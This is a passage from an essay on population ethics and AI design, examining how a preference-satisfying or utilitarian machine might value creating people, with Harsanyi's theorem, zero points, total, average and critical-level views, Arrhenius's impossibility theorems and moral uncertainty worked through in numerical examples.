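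Jeff McMahan distinguishes two roles that the good things in a life might play. They might give us a reason to create someone, or they might only cancel out the bad things. If they only cancel, the 7.6 of good in Nora's life more than cancels the 0.4 of bad, and creating her is permissible but not required. Mogensen also rejects the claim that the asymmetry supports ending procreation.

Thomas points out that the asymmetry also makes it permissible to choose extinction over a good future when those are the only two options. He adds that one might treat the asymmetry as only one consideration among several, so that others could still favour survival. Pummer takes a position of this kind. He thinks there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but that it does not come from the happiness of possible future people. Mogensen describes another possible source, the value of conserving good things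 that already exist. Frick and G. A. Cohen have defended this value, and it may apply to humanity itself.

A machine whose only objective is to satisfy preferences can't simply adopt the value of conserving humanity as a reason, because that value is supposed not to depend on whether anyone wants humanity conserved.

### Why Singer gave up preference utilitarianism

Singer became uneasy about the ledger. In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), he noted that the ledger would make it wrong, other things being equal, to have a child who would be very happy and satisfy nearly all, but not all, of her preferences. He tried comparing life to a long and uncertain journey. People who never set out lose nothing, but those who have put years of effort into reaching their goals lose a great deal if someone stops them. The comparison helps explain why killing someone is worse than not creating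 them, but it doesn't show how creating a person could be worthwhile when nobody would lose anything if that person never existed.

In the third edition (2011), Singer compared a universe of people living rich and joyful lives to one with no conscious beings. He saw that a debt view favours the second universe if the people in the first have any unsatisfied preferences. He argued that anyone who thinks the first is better needs to recognise some value that doesn't depend on preferences.

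By 2014, when he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek published *The Point of View of the Universe*, Singer had become a hedonistic utilitarian, believing that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The problem of possible preferences was only part of the reason. His earlier view owed much to R. M. Hare, his teacher at Oxford, who thought that moral judgements prescribe actions rather than describe moral facts. If there are no moral facts, people's preferences are an obvious place for ethics to start. But Parfit's work persuaded Singer that some things are worth wanting or avoiding, whatever anyone prefers.

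Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. This choice satisfies his preferences, yet it seems irrational, because agony is bad whatever day it falls on. If pain is bad for reasons that don't come from preferences, then pleasure can be good in the same way, and a joyful life can make the universe better even if nobody wanted it beforehand.

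Singer's solution would require Russell to give up his first principle, since the machine would have an objective other than satisfying human preferences. It would also make a happy new person a gain again, so a hedonistic machine would have its own reason to add people. The machine would then have to decide how much happiness a life must contain before adding it makes the world better.

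## Adding up utilities when the number of people varies

A machine that satisfies preferences faces much the same decision as a hedonistic one. If it adds up utilities, and one of its plans would create an extra person, it needs a threshold for how well that person's life must go to raise the sum. Russell defends adding up utilities mainly with Harsanyi's theorem, which doesn't help here because it assumes that the same people exist whatever the machine does.

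### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955. Imagine a machine that acts for *n* people who agree about how likely different events are. The theorem assumes that:

- each person *i* ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function $u_i$;
- the machine also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function, $W$;
- whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the machine is indifferent too.

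It follows that, for every outcome $x$,

$$W(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i(x) + b$$

where $a_i$ is the weight on person *i*'s utility and $b$ is a constant. The third assumption looks almost too modest to argue with, yet together with the other two it rules out every way of combining people's utilities except a weighted sum.

In *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003) prove a version that makes it easier to see why. Suppose a coin toss decides what happens, and two plans differ only if the coin lands heads. Since the machine compares expected values, the tails outcome cancels out. We could replace it with a better one for Alice in both plans, and the machine would still prefer the same plan. So adding one constant to Alice's utility under both plans, and a different one to Bob's, doesn't affect the ranking.

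If the machine is also impartial, then 5 for Alice and 0 for Bob is exactly as good as 0 for Alice and 5 for Bob. Adding 5 to Alice's utility in both cases shows that 10 for Alice and 0 for Bob is exactly as good as 5 each. Similar steps turn any distribution into an equal one with the same total. Among equal distributions, one with a higher utility for everyone is better, so the machine must always prefer the larger total.

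Without impartiality, the theorem does not require equal weights. Harsanyi argued separately that an impersonal agent should use equal weights, but *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee them unless the scale of each person's utility is meaningful. If we double all of Alice's utilities and halve her weight, the machine makes the same choices.

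Russell notes that Harsanyi also relied on an assumption he never stated, that people share the same beliefs. Suppose Alice wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Both are happy with a plan to go to the cinema if it rains and to the beach if it doesn't, because each expects to get their way. When people's beliefs differ like this, the weight on each person's utility has to shift over time towards those whose predictions turn out to be right. It is hard to say what weight that leaves for people who do not exist yet and so have made no predictions.

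Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem may not measure how well off people are. Suppose Alice is indifferent between a guaranteed well-being of 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0. We can represent her choices by the square root of her well-being, since 5 is halfway between 10 and 0, but a machine that added up such numbers would be adding square roots of well-being rather than well-being itself. Russell can partly avoid this objection because his machine is supposed to satisfy preferences rather than promote well-being. He has a weaker answer to Peter Diamond, who argued in 1967 that fair procedures matter. If Alice and Bob would benefit equally from the only dose of a medicine, Harsanyi's machine ranks tossing a coin for it and giving it to Alice equally.

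A learning machine will sometimes be wrong about what everyone wants, so it matters that the theorem still approximately holds when the errors are small. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a machine departs only slightly from people's unanimous preferences, its objective is still close to a weighted sum of their utilities.

The theorem requires the same people to exist under every option. Its third assumption applies when everyone is indifferent between two options, and "everyone" has to mean the same people under both. A couple and their two children might all be indifferent about having a third child. But if Broome is right that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, the third child can't be indifferent. The proof also needs a fixed set of people, because we can't add a constant to someone's utility under both options if that person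 exists under only one.

### The missing zero point

Suppose a machine that maximizes total utility must choose between a future with two people, each with a utility of 5, and a future with three people, each with a utility of 4. The totals are 10 and 12, so it chooses the future with three people. If we subtract 3 from everyone's utility, the totals become 4 and 3, and it chooses the future with two people.

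Suppose one future contains two people whose utilities total 10, and another contains three people whose utilities total 12. If we subtract *k* from each person's utility, the totals become 10 − 2*k* and 12 − 3*k*, so the ranking reverses when *k* is greater than 2. If both futures contained the same number of people, no value of *k* could reverse it. Changing the unit for everyone doesn't reverse the ranking either, since doubling every utility gives totals of 20 and 24.

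The machine could not learn from anyone's behaviour which set of numbers is right, because choices don't determine the zero point. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states this standard result formally. Someone who is indifferent between 5 for certain and an even chance of 3 or 7 on the first scale is indifferent between 2 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 4 on the second.

A designer could define the zero point instead of trying to observe it. Blackorby and colleagues give a score of zero to a life that is as good, for the person living it, as a life without any experiences. A viewer of Russell's two films could test this by comparing their own life with one spent entirely unconscious. They would exist in both lives, so they would not have to compare existence with non-existence, which is the puzzling comparison.

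People's choices between a given life and an unconscious one could still mislead a machine about how good that life is for them. A father might choose a wretched life over an unconscious one because his daughter exists only in the first. Blackorby and colleagues therefore refer to the choice of a rational, fully informed and self-interested person. A machine would have to work out what the father would choose if he cared only about himself, rather than what he actually prefers.

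Even a reliable zero would not determine how high a person's utility must be for adding them to improve the world. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) describes two ways to set that level, using either a single objective level for everybody or each individual's own preferences. The second requires guessing at the preferences of people who don't exist, though it may seem to suit Russell's machine better. The paper suggests averaging over the utility functions these people might have, weighted by probabilities that it describes as artificial.

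### Why death is not the zero

In note 17 to his ninth chapter, Russell suggests comparing the utilities of people who are already alive on a scale where immediate death is 0 and a maximally happy life is 1. The choice of zero is harmless for that purpose. Using the scale to decide whether to create people would be a mistake, because its zero is the value of dying now, which is not the value of never having lived.

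Suppose we measure the value of whole lives on a scale where a life without experiences is 0. Nora is 40, and her life so far has been very good, worth 30. She faces years of illness that will subtract 5, for a total of 25. Mina is also 40. Her life so far has been terrible, worth −30, but the rest will be mildly pleasant and add 5, for a total of −25.

If both care only about their own well-being, Nora would rather die now and Mina would rather live on, so Nora's future scores below 0 on Russell's scale and Mina's scores above 0. A machine that used these scores to decide what kinds of lives to create would avoid lives like Nora's, which are well worth living, and create lives like Mina's, which are not. Blackorby and colleagues avoid this error by using utilities for whole lifetimes.

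The zero on Russell's scale, immediate death, also moves as people age. For Nora it means a life of 20 years if she is 20 and a life of 60 years if she is 60, and neither is the same as never having lived.

Death also cuts off plans and leaves children without a parent, while never existing does neither. A mother who would endure almost anything to see her children grow up will rank dying now near the bottom, so even a very hard life gets a positive score. If she had never existed, she would have had no children to leave behind. A machine that treated death and never existing as equal would overestimate how good it is to create people who will want to keep living for the sake of others.

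A designer could instead use death at the moment of birth, which is closer to a life without experiences and doesn't change as people age. But nobody alive can still choose it, so the machine would rely on people's answers to a hypothetical question, and would have to exclude from those answers their concern for their parents' grief.

### Three ways of adding up

Once a designer has chosen a common unit and a zero, there are several ways to combine utilities. The total view ranks plans by the sum from the valley example, $V_{\text{total}}(a) = \sum_{i \in P(a)} u_i(a)$, where $P(a)$ is the set of people who will ever live under plan $a$. The average view divides this sum by the number of those people, $n(a)$:

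$$V_{\text{average}}(a) = \frac{1}{n(a)} \sum_{i \in P(a)} u_i(a)$$

The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, *c*, for each person before adding:

$$V_{\text{critical}}(a) = \sum_{i \in P(a)} \left[u_i(a) - c\right]$$

Here *c* is the neutral level, the lifetime utility at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Economists call it the critical level. In *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, Blackorby and Donaldson (1984) derived a class of rules of this type from axioms. The total view is the special case where *c* is zero.

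The views disagree about the choice between two people and three.

| View | Two people at 5 | Three people at 4 | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 12 | Three people |
| Average | 5 | 4 | Two people |
| Critical-level, *c* = 1 | 8 | 9 | Three people |
| Critical-level, *c* = 3 | 4 | 3 | Two people |

The last row has the same totals as when we subtracted 3 from everyone's utility. Moving everyone's zero up by 3 gives the same ranking as requiring a life to reach 3 before it counts as an improvement. The two changes mean different things, though, because the zero is where a life becomes worth living for the person who has it, while the neutral level is where adding that life makes the world better. A designer who doesn't know where the zero is can't tell whether a neutral level of 3 excludes only miserable lives or also many decent ones.

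The average view has an advantage for a machine that learns from behaviour, because it doesn't need a zero point on the utility scale. If we subtract 3 from everyone's utility, the averages fall from 5 and 4 to 2 and 1, and the population of two is still better. Russell doesn't choose between the average and the total. On page 219 of *Human Compatible*, he considers maximising the sum of everyone's utilities, and on the next page he describes Harsanyi as having shown that moral decisions should maximise the average. The two rules rank outcomes the same way when the population is fixed, but a machine that decides how many people there will be would have to use one or the other.

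### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives with a utility of 100 each, for a total of one trillion. Eleven trillion people with a utility of 0.1 each have a total of 1.1 trillion, so the total view ranks the second population higher, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

Some philosophers accept this. *Population Ethics* collects several reasons to distrust our reaction to the example. People are bad at imagining very large numbers and at grasping how small amounts add up. They may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one, even though the person living it has, by definition, reason to be glad of it. They may also imagine themselves in one of the two populations and prefer to be among the ten billion. In practice, the total view need not favour a huge population,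 because crowding could make everyone's life worse.

The second of these replies depends on having the zero in the right place. Suppose a designer sets it one unit too low, so that the machine adds 1 to everyone's true score. The ten billion excellent lives now count as 101 each, or 1.01 trillion in total. Eleven trillion people whose true score is −0.9 count as 0.1 each, or 1.1 trillion in total. The machine would rank the eleven trillion lives higher, even though they are not worth living. An error of one unit would hardly matter for ten billion people at 100, but it does more damage as the population grows and its lives get closer to zero.

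### Averages and miserable lives

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding people can never make up for a lower average. But suppose that only one person exists, in agony, with a utility of −100. If a machine creates a million more people at −99, the average rises to about −99, so the average view counts this as an improvement, even though the total falls from −100 to about −99 million. It is hard to imagine anyone wanting a machine to do this.

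The average view also makes the value of a new life depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. A child with a utility of 4 makes the world worse if everyone else who ever lives averages 5, but better if they average 2. An assistant using this view to advise a couple on whether to have a third child might therefore have to estimate how well people lived in ancient Sumer.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that as the population unaffected by a choice grows, the average view's rankings converge on those of a critical-level view whose neutral level is that population's average utility. The same is true of compromise views on which each extra person adds less value as the population grows. So if the unaffected population is large enough, a designer who chose an average to avoid setting a neutral level would in effect still have one, set by the average utility of unaffected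 people, including those who lived in the past.

Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, use an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. If the same people are already dead under both options, how well they lived should not affect the choice. Critical-level views satisfy this axiom because what a new person adds depends only on that person's own utility.

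### Positive neutral levels and the Sadistic Conclusion

Raising the neutral level above zero also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. If *c* is 5, each life at 0.1 counts as −4.9, and no number of them can outweigh ten billion excellent lives. But any life between 0 and 5 counts as a loss, even though it is worth living.

This leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. Suppose a machine must add either ten people at −10 or 100 people at 3. If *c* is 5, the first group counts for 10 × (−15) = −150 and the second for 100 × (−2) = −200, so the machine creates the ten people whose lives are not worth living. The average view has the same problem. If 100 people have lives at 10, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 50 people at 8 lowers it to about 9.3.

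A lower neutral level makes the Sadistic Conclusion less severe. If *c* is 1, the ten bad lives count for −110 and the hundred good ones for +200. But lowering *c* toward zero brings the view closer to the Repugnant Conclusion, since enough lives just above *c* can always outweigh a smaller population of excellent ones.

*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* raises a further problem. If the neutral level *c* is 5, a world of ten billion people at exactly 5 has a value of zero, so a world with only one person, at 5.1, would be better because its value is 0.1. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that views of this kind also depend on where one life ends and another begins. Suppose someone's memories and character change completely at 40, and each half of the life is worth 5. If *c* is 3, the view gives this a value of 7 if it is one life and 4 if it is two, even though the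 halves add up to 10 either way.

One way to soften these results is to replace the single neutral level with a critical range, perhaps from 0 to 5. Adding a life whose welfare falls within this range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. *Population Ethics* points out that this avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. However, ten billion excellent lives are then no longer better than trillions of lives barely worth living, because the two populations can't be compared.

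*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues that this sort of incomparability causes trouble when chance is involved. Suppose Nora and Mina don't exist yet, and each would have a life at 3. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides which of them will exist. Under the second, both will exist if the coin lands heads and neither if it lands tails. Each has an even chance of existing under either plan. If the lives under the first plan are raised to 3.1, that plan gives each woman slightly better prospects, so it seems better. Yet one life at 3.1 is not better than two lives at 3 or no lives, because so small an improvement doesn't make the outcomes comparable. The first plan would then be better even though none of its possible results is better than any possible result of the second. A defender of critical ranges could deny that a chance of existing is part of anyone's prospects,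 but would then need another way to assess risks for people who may never live.

### What extending the theorem requires

Several people have extended Harsanyi's theorem to populations of different sizes. Such an extension might show which of these views a machine should use, but each version needs an extra assumption about the value of adding a person.

Blackorby and colleagues consider plans under which some people exist only if events turn out a certain way. For example, Alice might have a utility of 10 if it rains and 20 if it doesn't, while Bob exists only if it rains and has a utility of 12. Bob has no utility level if it stays dry, so we can't calculate his expected utility. Their extra axiom is that adding a person at some fixed utility level, zero or higher, leaves the ranking unchanged. We can then add Bob to the dry outcome at that level, treat him as existing either way, and apply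 the original theorem.

The machine must therefore follow a critical-level view, maximising the expected value of the sum of $u_i - c$. The theorem shows that $c$ can't be negative but doesn't determine its value. Much of this result comes from the axiom's assumption that there is a single neutral level.

Blackorby and colleagues then weaken the axiom by letting the neutral level depend on how many people there are and how well off they are. They prove that, given the other axioms, the level can depend on the number of people but not on their utilities. This excludes the average view, whose neutral level is the average utility of everyone else. The proof relies heavily on the requirement that the level never be negative. If the level rose and fell with people's utilities, it would drop below zero in a miserable enough population, and adding a bad life would then count as an improvement.

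An example from the same paper shows how much depends on *c*. In 2100, astronomers discover an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth. If people do nothing, ten billion people will have lived with an average utility of 50. A very expensive programme has an even chance of diverting it. If it succeeds, 20 billion people will ever live, with an average of 40. If it fails, the total will again be ten billion, with an average of 35 because of what they gave up. In billions, trying is better if

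$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 20(40 - c) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10(35 - c) > 10(50 - c)$$

which is true when *c* is below 15. On the total view, trying scores 575 and doing nothing scores 500. With *c* at 20, trying scores 275 and doing nothing scores 300. The average view also recommends doing nothing, since the expected average is 37.5 if people try and 50 if they don't. A machine could satisfy every one of Blackorby and colleagues' axioms and still let the asteroid hit.

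McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, instead treat never existing as one more condition a person could be in. They assume that two lotteries are equally good if they give each possible person the same prospects, and that when everyone in a group faces the same prospect, the machine ranks their prospects as it would for one person. They also assume a form of impartiality that lets us swap people's positions in one branch of a lottery.

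These axioms allow at most one overall ranking. To find it, we list everyone who might exist under either plan and imagine a person with an equal chance of being each of them. For the choice between two people at 5 and three at 4, the list has three people. The first plan gives the imaginary person a two-thirds chance of 5 and a one-third chance of never existing, and the second gives 4 for certain. If never existing has a value of *v* and we use expected utility, the first plan is worth (10 + *v*)/3. That is about 3.3 when *v* is 0, which makes the second plan better, and about 4.3 when *v* is 3, which makes the first plan better.

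This method uses averages, but it differs from the average view because the list can also include people who will certainly never exist. Adding them must not change the ranking, so the theorem requires a condition called Omega Independence. Under this condition, if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we combine each with the same chance of never existing. A designer must still choose the value of never existing, which in the expected-utility case plays the same role as *c*.

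Anyone who agrees with Broome about existence can still use McCarthy and colleagues' theorem, but they must get *v* from a judgement about which worlds are better, not from what is good for individuals. Harriet's choices about her own life don't contain such a judgement.

Another extension, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023), derives a family of additive rules without assuming expected utility theory. Maximising the expected total is the simplest of these rules.

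### Respecting people's attitudes to risk

Expected utility leaves no room for a kind of caution that many people seem to have. Someone might prefer 3 for certain to an even chance of 10 or 0, even if those numbers fully reflect how much they value each outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which this can be rational. In her formula, a gamble that gives at least $x$, and $y$ with probability $p$, is worth

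$$x + r(p)(y - x)$$

where $r$ represents the person's attitude to risk. If $r(p) = p^2$, an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth only 2.5. Buchak also argues that when we choose for people whose attitude we don't know, we should err on the side of caution.

This could count against preventing human extinction. Suppose survival has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20. With $r(p) = p^2$, the value of survival is −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, so a cautious machine would choose extinction.

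Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that respecting future people's attitudes to risk does not require this. He argues that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies.

When the population is fixed, respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to require valuing each person's prospects first and then adding up the results. Suppose 1,000 people could each have 3 units for certain or toss their own coin for 10 or 0, and all of them prefer the 3. If they all toss, the total will almost certainly be close to 5,000, compared with 3,000 if they don't. A machine that was cautious only about the total would therefore make them all toss, although none of them wants to.

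The same method goes badly wrong for people who may never exist. Suppose each of the 100 trillion possible people in Roberts's argument has a one-in-a-trillion chance of living, and never existing counts as zero. If everyone who lives will have a utility of 8, expected utility gives their lives a combined value of 800. With $r(p) = p^2$, each person's chance of a good life gets almost no weight, and the combined value is less than a billionth of a unit. If everyone who lives will instead have a utility of −8, the combined value is about −1,600. An AI using this method would try to prevent nearly all births, because a tiny chance of a bad life would far outweigh an equal chance of a good one.

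McCarthy and colleagues' theorem allows for risk aversion in principle, but this version violates Omega Independence. An 80 per cent chance of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of −10 is worth 2.8, which is better than 2.5 for certain. If we combine each with an even chance of never existing, the gamble is worth −0.3 and the other prospect about 0.6, so the order reverses. A machine using this rule could reverse its ranking of two plans just because a designer had added people to the list who will never exist under either.

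## Impossibility theorems and machines unsure of their objective

The total, average and critical-level views all have implications that most people reject. Russell hopes that a few missing axioms would point to a better view. But for several short lists of plausible conditions, philosophers have proved that no formula, including any discovered later, can satisfy every condition on the list.

### Parfit's mere addition paradox

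The best-known conflict of this kind comes from *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit compares populations like these:

| Population | Who lives in it | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A+ | the same 10 people at 10, and 10 more at 4 | 140 | 7 |
| B | 20 people at 8 | 160 | 8 |

Suppose the extra people in A+ live on an island that the others never hear of. Their lives are worth living and they take nothing from anyone, so it is hard to see how A+ could be worse than A. B has higher total and average welfare than A+ and no inequality, so it seems better. If any two populations can be ranked and A+ is not worse than A, then A+ is at least as good as A, so B must be better than A.

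Many people could accept that, since 8 is not much less than 10. But we can repeat the two moves as often as we like. In each round, we double the population by adding people at 40 per cent of the current level, and then move everyone to 80 per cent of that level. After 10 rounds there are 10,240 people at about 1.1, and after 20 rounds there are about 10.5 million people at about 0.12. Someone who accepts every step but still thinks A is better than the last population has cyclic judgments.

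A machine with a utility function gives each population a number, so it can't reproduce the cycle and must reject at least one of the judgments. Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may run in cycles. A machine built on that idea would be easy to exploit. If it preferred each population in the cycle to the one before, someone could charge it a small fee for every exchange until it was back where it started.

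### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. He has since proved several more theorems of this type. The simplest, as Eckersley presents it, has four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal:

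- **Quality.** There is at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
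- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- **Dominance addition.** Adding people with positive welfare while making everyone else better off does not make a population worse.

To see why they conflict, suppose that 10 people at 100 are the population that the quality condition describes, and that a utility of 3 counts as very low. (Anyone who thinks 10 people too few can multiply all the populations by a billion.) Then:

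1. By dominance addition, 10 people at 101 together with 990 people at 1 are at least as good as 10 people at 100.
2. By inequality aversion, 1,000 people at 2 are at least as good as that mixed population.
3. By egalitarian dominance, 1,000 people at 3 are better than 1,000 people at 2.
4. By quality, 10 people at 100 are at least as good as 1,000 people at 3.

It follows that a population of 10 people at 100 is better than itself, which is impossible. The number 990 makes the totals in step 2 equal, at 2,000. Someone who cares less about equality might want a larger group, but the proof works with any large enough number.

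The total view violates quality. The average view violates dominance addition because the 990 newcomers lower the average from 100 to 2. A critical-level view with a neutral level of 5 also violates dominance addition, because it counts each newcomer as −4. Rejecting inequality aversion would mean that, for some levels, no number of small gains to other people could outweigh large losses to 10 people. Egalitarian dominance is the hardest condition to doubt, and *Reconstructing Arrhenius* lists it among the conditions of all six of Arrhenius's theorems.

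### Why learning from people does not help

Eckersley, whose paper has the subtitle "why your AGI should not have a utility function", argues that designers can't avoid choosing which condition to drop by following Russell's third principle and letting the machine learn people's preferences about populations. If the machine ends up with a utility function, or any other complete ranking, the theorems apply even if it learned that ranking from people. People who compare two outcomes at a time will also give the machine conflicting answers.

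Suppose trainers show Harriet populations A, A+ and B in pairs. She always says that A+ is better than A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. The trainers fit a score to each population, so that the gap between two scores gives the probability that she prefers one to the other. If she sees each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three populations the same score, and the machine treats them as equally good. If she sees A and B together ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, then A+, then B. It gives a probability of about 92 per cent that she prefers A to B, but only about 22 per cent for each of her other two preferences, although she states those just as consistently. The ranking therefore depends on how often the trainers ask about each pair.

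Eckersley argues that the same tensions already arise on a small scale, before machines shape whole populations. A system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests has to trade off how long patients live, how well they live and whether they can have children. The theorems also apply to health services that count quality-weighted years of life, whether or not they use computers.

A designer could try to combine the rival goals of total and average welfare by setting an exchange rate between them. Suppose the two get equal weight for today's population of eight billion, by adding the total to eight billion times the average. If technology later allows eight trillion people, the average will count for only a thousandth as much as the total. Eckersley thinks that more elaborate schemes, such as an imaginary parliament in which moral theories vote, have a version of the same problem and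 do not escape the theorems.

Anyone who still wants a complete ranking must accept one of the unwelcome results. Many philosophers do this, but Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while experts are so uncertain and the public has reached no consensus.

### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley himself proposes letting the machine leave some comparisons open. It could judge one outcome better than another, judge the two equally good, or find that it cannot rank them. Developers already let people say they are unsure which of two options is better, but their systems treat this answer as a near tie or as no information. Eckersley thinks it sometimes means the person is torn between goals that cannot be traded against each other.

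Eckersley proves that a machine cannot leave only one comparison open and keep the rest. Suppose it accepts the first three steps of Arrhenius's argument and leaves the fourth open. The first three already imply that 1,000 people at 3 are better than 10 people at 100, so they settle the fourth comparison. The same reasoning applies whichever comparison is left open, because the other steps in a cycle always settle it. The machine must therefore be uncertain about at least two conditions.

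Uncertainty about two of the four conditions can be enough, as a critical range shows. Suppose the machine ranks one population above another only if it is better at every neutral level from 0 to 5. Adding the 990 people at 1 makes the outcome neither better nor worse, so dominance addition is uncertain. The machine also can't rank 10 people at 100 against 1,000 people at 3, so quality is uncertain too. It can still accept the other two conditions in full. Eckersley cites a similar theory of Broome's, in which the neutral level is vague, as a plausible example.

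Treating the two populations as incomparable helps less than it seems to, because a machine that can't rank the huge population against the excellent one has no reason to avoid creating the huge one. Nebel's *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015) agrees that incomparable values may help with these problems, but argues that a difference in the number of people alone doesn't make two populations incomparable.

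Eckersley's second result concerns a machine that gives each comparison a probability, for example a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another. Any single complete ranking must violate at least one of the *n* judgments in a cycle. The probabilities of violating each of them therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be

$$\frac{1}{n}$$

or more. With the four steps of Arrhenius's argument, the machine must give at least one of them a 25 per cent chance of being wrong.

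This minimum is small for longer cycles. Twenty rounds of mere addition involve 40 judgments, plus the final judgment that A is better than the outcome they lead to. A machine could be 97.6 per cent confident in each of the 41 without inconsistency. Many people may be in a similar state of mind, finding each step almost certainly right but doubting that all of them are.

### When the machine cannot rank its options

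A machine that leaves some comparisons undecided still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal.

Doing nothing also leads to some population, so the machine may be unable to rank it against the alternatives. Treating unranked options as equally good leads to a contradiction. With a critical range from 0 to 5, the machine can't rank 10 people at 100 against either 1,000 people at 2 or 1,000 people at 3. If it treated both pairs as equal, it would have to regard the two larger populations as equally good, although everyone is better off at 3.

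A machine that chooses at random when neither option is better can do damage by making several such choices in a row. Suppose a machine with this critical range plans housing for a village of 10 people, each at welfare level 10. In spring, it can approve new homes, which would allow another 10 people to be born later, each at welfare level 4. At a neutral level of 0, approval raises the village's score from 100 to 140. At a neutral level of 5, it lowers the score from 50 to 40. Neither plan is better, so the machine may approve the homes.

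In autumn, before anyone has conceived a child, the machine can cancel the contract and pay a penalty that would leave the villagers at 9.5. At a neutral level of 0, cancelling lowers the score from 140 to 95, but at 5 it raises the score from 40 to 45. Again neither plan is better, so the machine may cancel. The village then has the same 10 people at 9.5 instead of 10, which is worse at every neutral level. If this happened 20 times, their lives would fall to 0 without the machine ever choosing an option worse than the alternative it had at the time.

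A machine that foresaw the whole sequence could avoid it by choosing among complete plans. If it did not foresee the offer to cancel, it would need a record of what it had turned down and a rule against accepting anything worse than that. With both, the village's machine would refuse to cancel the homes. Eckersley suggests that machines that learn one comparison at a time may need to keep records and feel something like "regret" about past actions.

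But the record would have to cover every machine and official involved in the decision, since one could approve the homes and another cancel them. The record would also gradually commit the machine to a more definite view of the neutral level. Approving the homes is an improvement only if that level is below 4. A machine that approves them by chance, and then won't reverse the approval, behaves as if the level were below 4.

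A machine can choose more easily if it can estimate how likely each action is to be best. Eckersley suggests that it could take the likeliest action if that action leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This rule ignores how much is at stake. If an action has a 90 per cent chance of being slightly better and a 10 per cent chance of being disastrous, the machine should hesitate, but under this rule it could act because the margin is large.

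### Weighting moral theories by probability

The usual way to take the stakes into account is to treat moral theories like predictions about the weather. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, study what follows if we give each population axiology a probability and choose the option with the highest expected moral value. If $p_j$ is the probability of theory $j$, and $V_j(a)$ is the value of plan $a$ according to that theory, the machine maximises

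$$\sum_j p_j V_j(a)$$

They prefer this to following whichever theory seems most probable. Someone considering many theories might give the most probable one only a 10 per cent chance of being right. Following it would then sometimes mean choosing an option while 90 per cent sure that another was much better.

Adding up value across moral theories requires a common scale, much as adding up utilities across people does. Greaves and Ord compare 4 people with an average welfare of 50, for a total of 200, and 16 people with an average of 25, for a total of 400. If the total and average views are equally likely and we use these numbers as they stand, the larger population wins, because a gain of 200 in the total outweighs a loss of 25 in the average. If we multiply all the average view's values by a million, the smaller population wins, even though the average view still ranks everything the same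 way.

For large populations, the scale matters less than one might expect. Suppose a machine is 99 per cent confident in the average view and 1 per cent confident in the total view. It can add one person with a utility of 4 to a population with an average utility of 10. The total view counts this as a gain of 4. The average view counts it as a loss of 6 divided by the new number of people, so the loss shrinks as the population grows. If the two scales match one to one, the machine adds the person once there are about 150 people. If we multiply the values of the average view by a million, that threshold rises to about 150 million.

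Greaves and Ord show that the total view eventually prevails in the same way over several rival theories, as long as its probability is above zero. The rivals include the average view, compromise views on which extra people matter less and less, and two person-affecting views. They find this result for adding a person, reducing the risk of extinction and settling other planets.

They also estimate whether real populations are large enough. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that everyone now alive could reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being. The sacrifice is equivalent to seven million lives. On the total view, the expected benefit is 700 million lives, so the net gain is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. A machine would therefore accept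 the sacrifice if it thought the total view at least about 1 per cent as likely as the person-affecting view. For a plan to settle 100,000 planets, they estimate a ratio of 100 million to one.

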